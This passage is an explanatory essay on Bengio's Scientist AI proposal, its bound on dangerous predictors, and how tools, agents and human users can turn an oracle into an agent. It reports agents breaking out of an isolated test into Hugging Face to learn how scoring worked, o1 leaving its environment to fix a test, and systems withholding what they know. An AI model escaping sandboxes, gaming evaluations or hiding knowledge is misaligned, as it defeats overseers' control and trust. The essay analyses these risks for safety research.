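The paper's main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor by accident. Imagine sorting all possible Predictors into bands according to their training scores. Let R be the largest share of dangerous ones in any band before training, and let C be the most that training can multiply this share. Then

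probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. The proof takes only a few lines. The difficult part is showing that C and R are small, which the paper argues but doesn't prove.

The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In the paper's example, a Predictor checks the messages of a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require it to approve 100 bad messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that would make all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper offers this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. A single false belief, such as that flattery is harmless, could cause all 10,000 mistakes, and the share of Predictors that hold it might not be small.

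C should be small because training never rewards harm and so could favour dangerous Predictors only by coincidence. The paper suggests a test in which researchers train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

The theorem also measures danger by what an ideal reasoner with the same data and starting assumptions would expect. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, this reasoner will miss it too, and a harmful Predictor may count as safe. The same would happen if the starting assumptions were malign in the way Christiano feared.

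Other parts of the case depend on unlimited resources. Under the paper's assumptions, the Predictor's answers approach the correct probabilities as computing power grows, but real training stops long before reaching that limit.

The paper replies to several objections, including that an AI trained to predict accurately might learn to make the world more predictable. It replies that training on fixed data never rewards this. Another is the problem Christiano, Cotra and Xu raised, that a system may not report what it knows. Scientist AI has to write out the statements behind an answer and give each one a probability. A misleading explanation should make these probabilities inconsistent, which lowers the training score. The paper admits that this method can't uncover knowledge the system doesn't express in words.

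Bengio founded LawZero to develop Scientist AI. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero had started in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, and that researchers were still building the honest AI. The published case for Scientist AI is mostly theoretical. The 2026 paper lists what the labelling stage must achieve but gives no finished algorithm and leaves experiments on that stage to future work. According to the 2025 paper, researchers had tried the proposed methods of weighing theories only in narrow fields, with networks much smaller than leading models.

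### From chat to agents

Meanwhile, companies turned their chatbots into agents. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the chatbot answered from what it had learned in training and couldn't search the web. In February 2025 OpenAI added Deep Research, which spends up to half an hour searching and reading before it writes a report. That July the company added an agent that operates its own virtual computer.

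OpenAI's own tests from 2025 give some idea of what searching and running code add to an answer:

| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, facts that are hard to find online | GPT-4o | 0.6% | 1.9% (search) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions in many fields | GPT-5 | 24.8% | 35.2% (search and code) |
| AIME 2025, a school mathematics contest | o4-mini | 92.7% | 99.5% (code) |

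Access to search made little difference to GPT-4o's score on BrowseComp, but Deep Research scored 51.5%. Deep Research was a stronger model that OpenAI had trained to search persistently and revise its plan as it read. The comparison favours Deep Research, because its training included similar tasks and the question writers chose questions that earlier models failed. The result still supports Gwern's claim that learning to choose what to read next can greatly improve answers.

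Delegating parts of a question can also help. In June 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which one Claude model divides a question among several others that search at the same time. The system scored 90% higher than a single model on the company's internal test, but it also processed about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat, so part of the gain came from doing more work.

Usage figures are more mixed, and people clearly want both answers and completed tasks. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) classified about 49% of messages as requests for information or advice, and 40% as requests to complete a task, often a piece of writing. The first group was growing faster. Anthropic found that the share of Claude conversations in which users handed over a whole task rose from 27% to 39% between late 2024 and August 2025. These figures predate the much more capable agents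 of 2026.

All the gains in the table come from reading and calculating. An oracle could keep many of these gains by searching a stored copy of the web and running code on a sealed computer, which is close to the "safe set of simple actions" that Karnofsky allowed. The evidence is much weaker for actions such as sending emails, spending money or changing other people's computers. These actions make a system more useful to someone who wants a task done, but they rarely make an answer more accurate.

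The difficulty is keeping the computer sealed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigators concluded in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Yudkowsky warned in 2008 about this kind of behavior, in which a system takes unexpected actions in the world while trying to do well on a limited task. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites a milder case in which OpenAI's o1 left its test environment to fix a broken test. The page argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven.

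Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), treats such incidents as a reason to look for the causes of misbehaviour before choosing a remedy. The 2026 LawZero paper attributes misbehaviour to imitation of people and to training that rewards results. On that view, the break-in is evidence against current training methods, not against systems trained only to predict. The incidents fit both this explanation and that of Yudkowsky's side, which can answer that nobody has yet built a prediction-only system as capable as those agents.

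### When people carry out the answers

Gwern used Karnofsky's own example, Google Maps, to argue against him. Google Maps doesn't control any cars, but millions of drivers follow its directions, and this changes the traffic. If each driver takes the route that is quickest for them, everyone can end up slower. In a standard textbook example, 4,000 drivers each need 65 minutes to cross a city. When a shortcut that takes no time to drive opens, every driver uses it and the journey takes 80 minutes.

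In 2005, Michael Wilson made a similar point about plans. When a person carries out an oracle's plan without understanding it, the two together work much like an agent, with the person taking the actions that the oracle can't. They are slower than an agent, though, and the person can stop halfway. How much protection this gives depends on whether the person can recognise a bad step, an ability people may lose after years of relying on directions.

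The plan might also remove the person from the process. *Tools want to become agents* considers an AI that must find the best way to achieve a goal with its owner's resources. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better at the job than anybody the owner could hire, so an honest answer to "What is the best plan?" could be to let the AI do it. Bengio and colleagues described an even simpler way this could happen, in which a user keeps asking Scientist AI what an agent would do next, carries out each answer and reports the result. A short program could do the user's part. They proposed having a second copy of the system block dangerous questions and answers, and added that technical measures wouldn't be enough without laws and treaties.

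Human approval also becomes impractical as the number of actions grows. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions a day and a person spends a minute on each, the reviews take nearly 17 hours. A non-agentic predictor could do most of this reviewing. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch and the predictor forecasts the likely consequences, while independent checks and operational controls provide further protection. The combined system acts in the world, even though its predictor only answers questions. If Scientist AI succeeds, many people may therefore use it as a component of an agent. LawZero's theorem doesn't establish that such agents would be safe.
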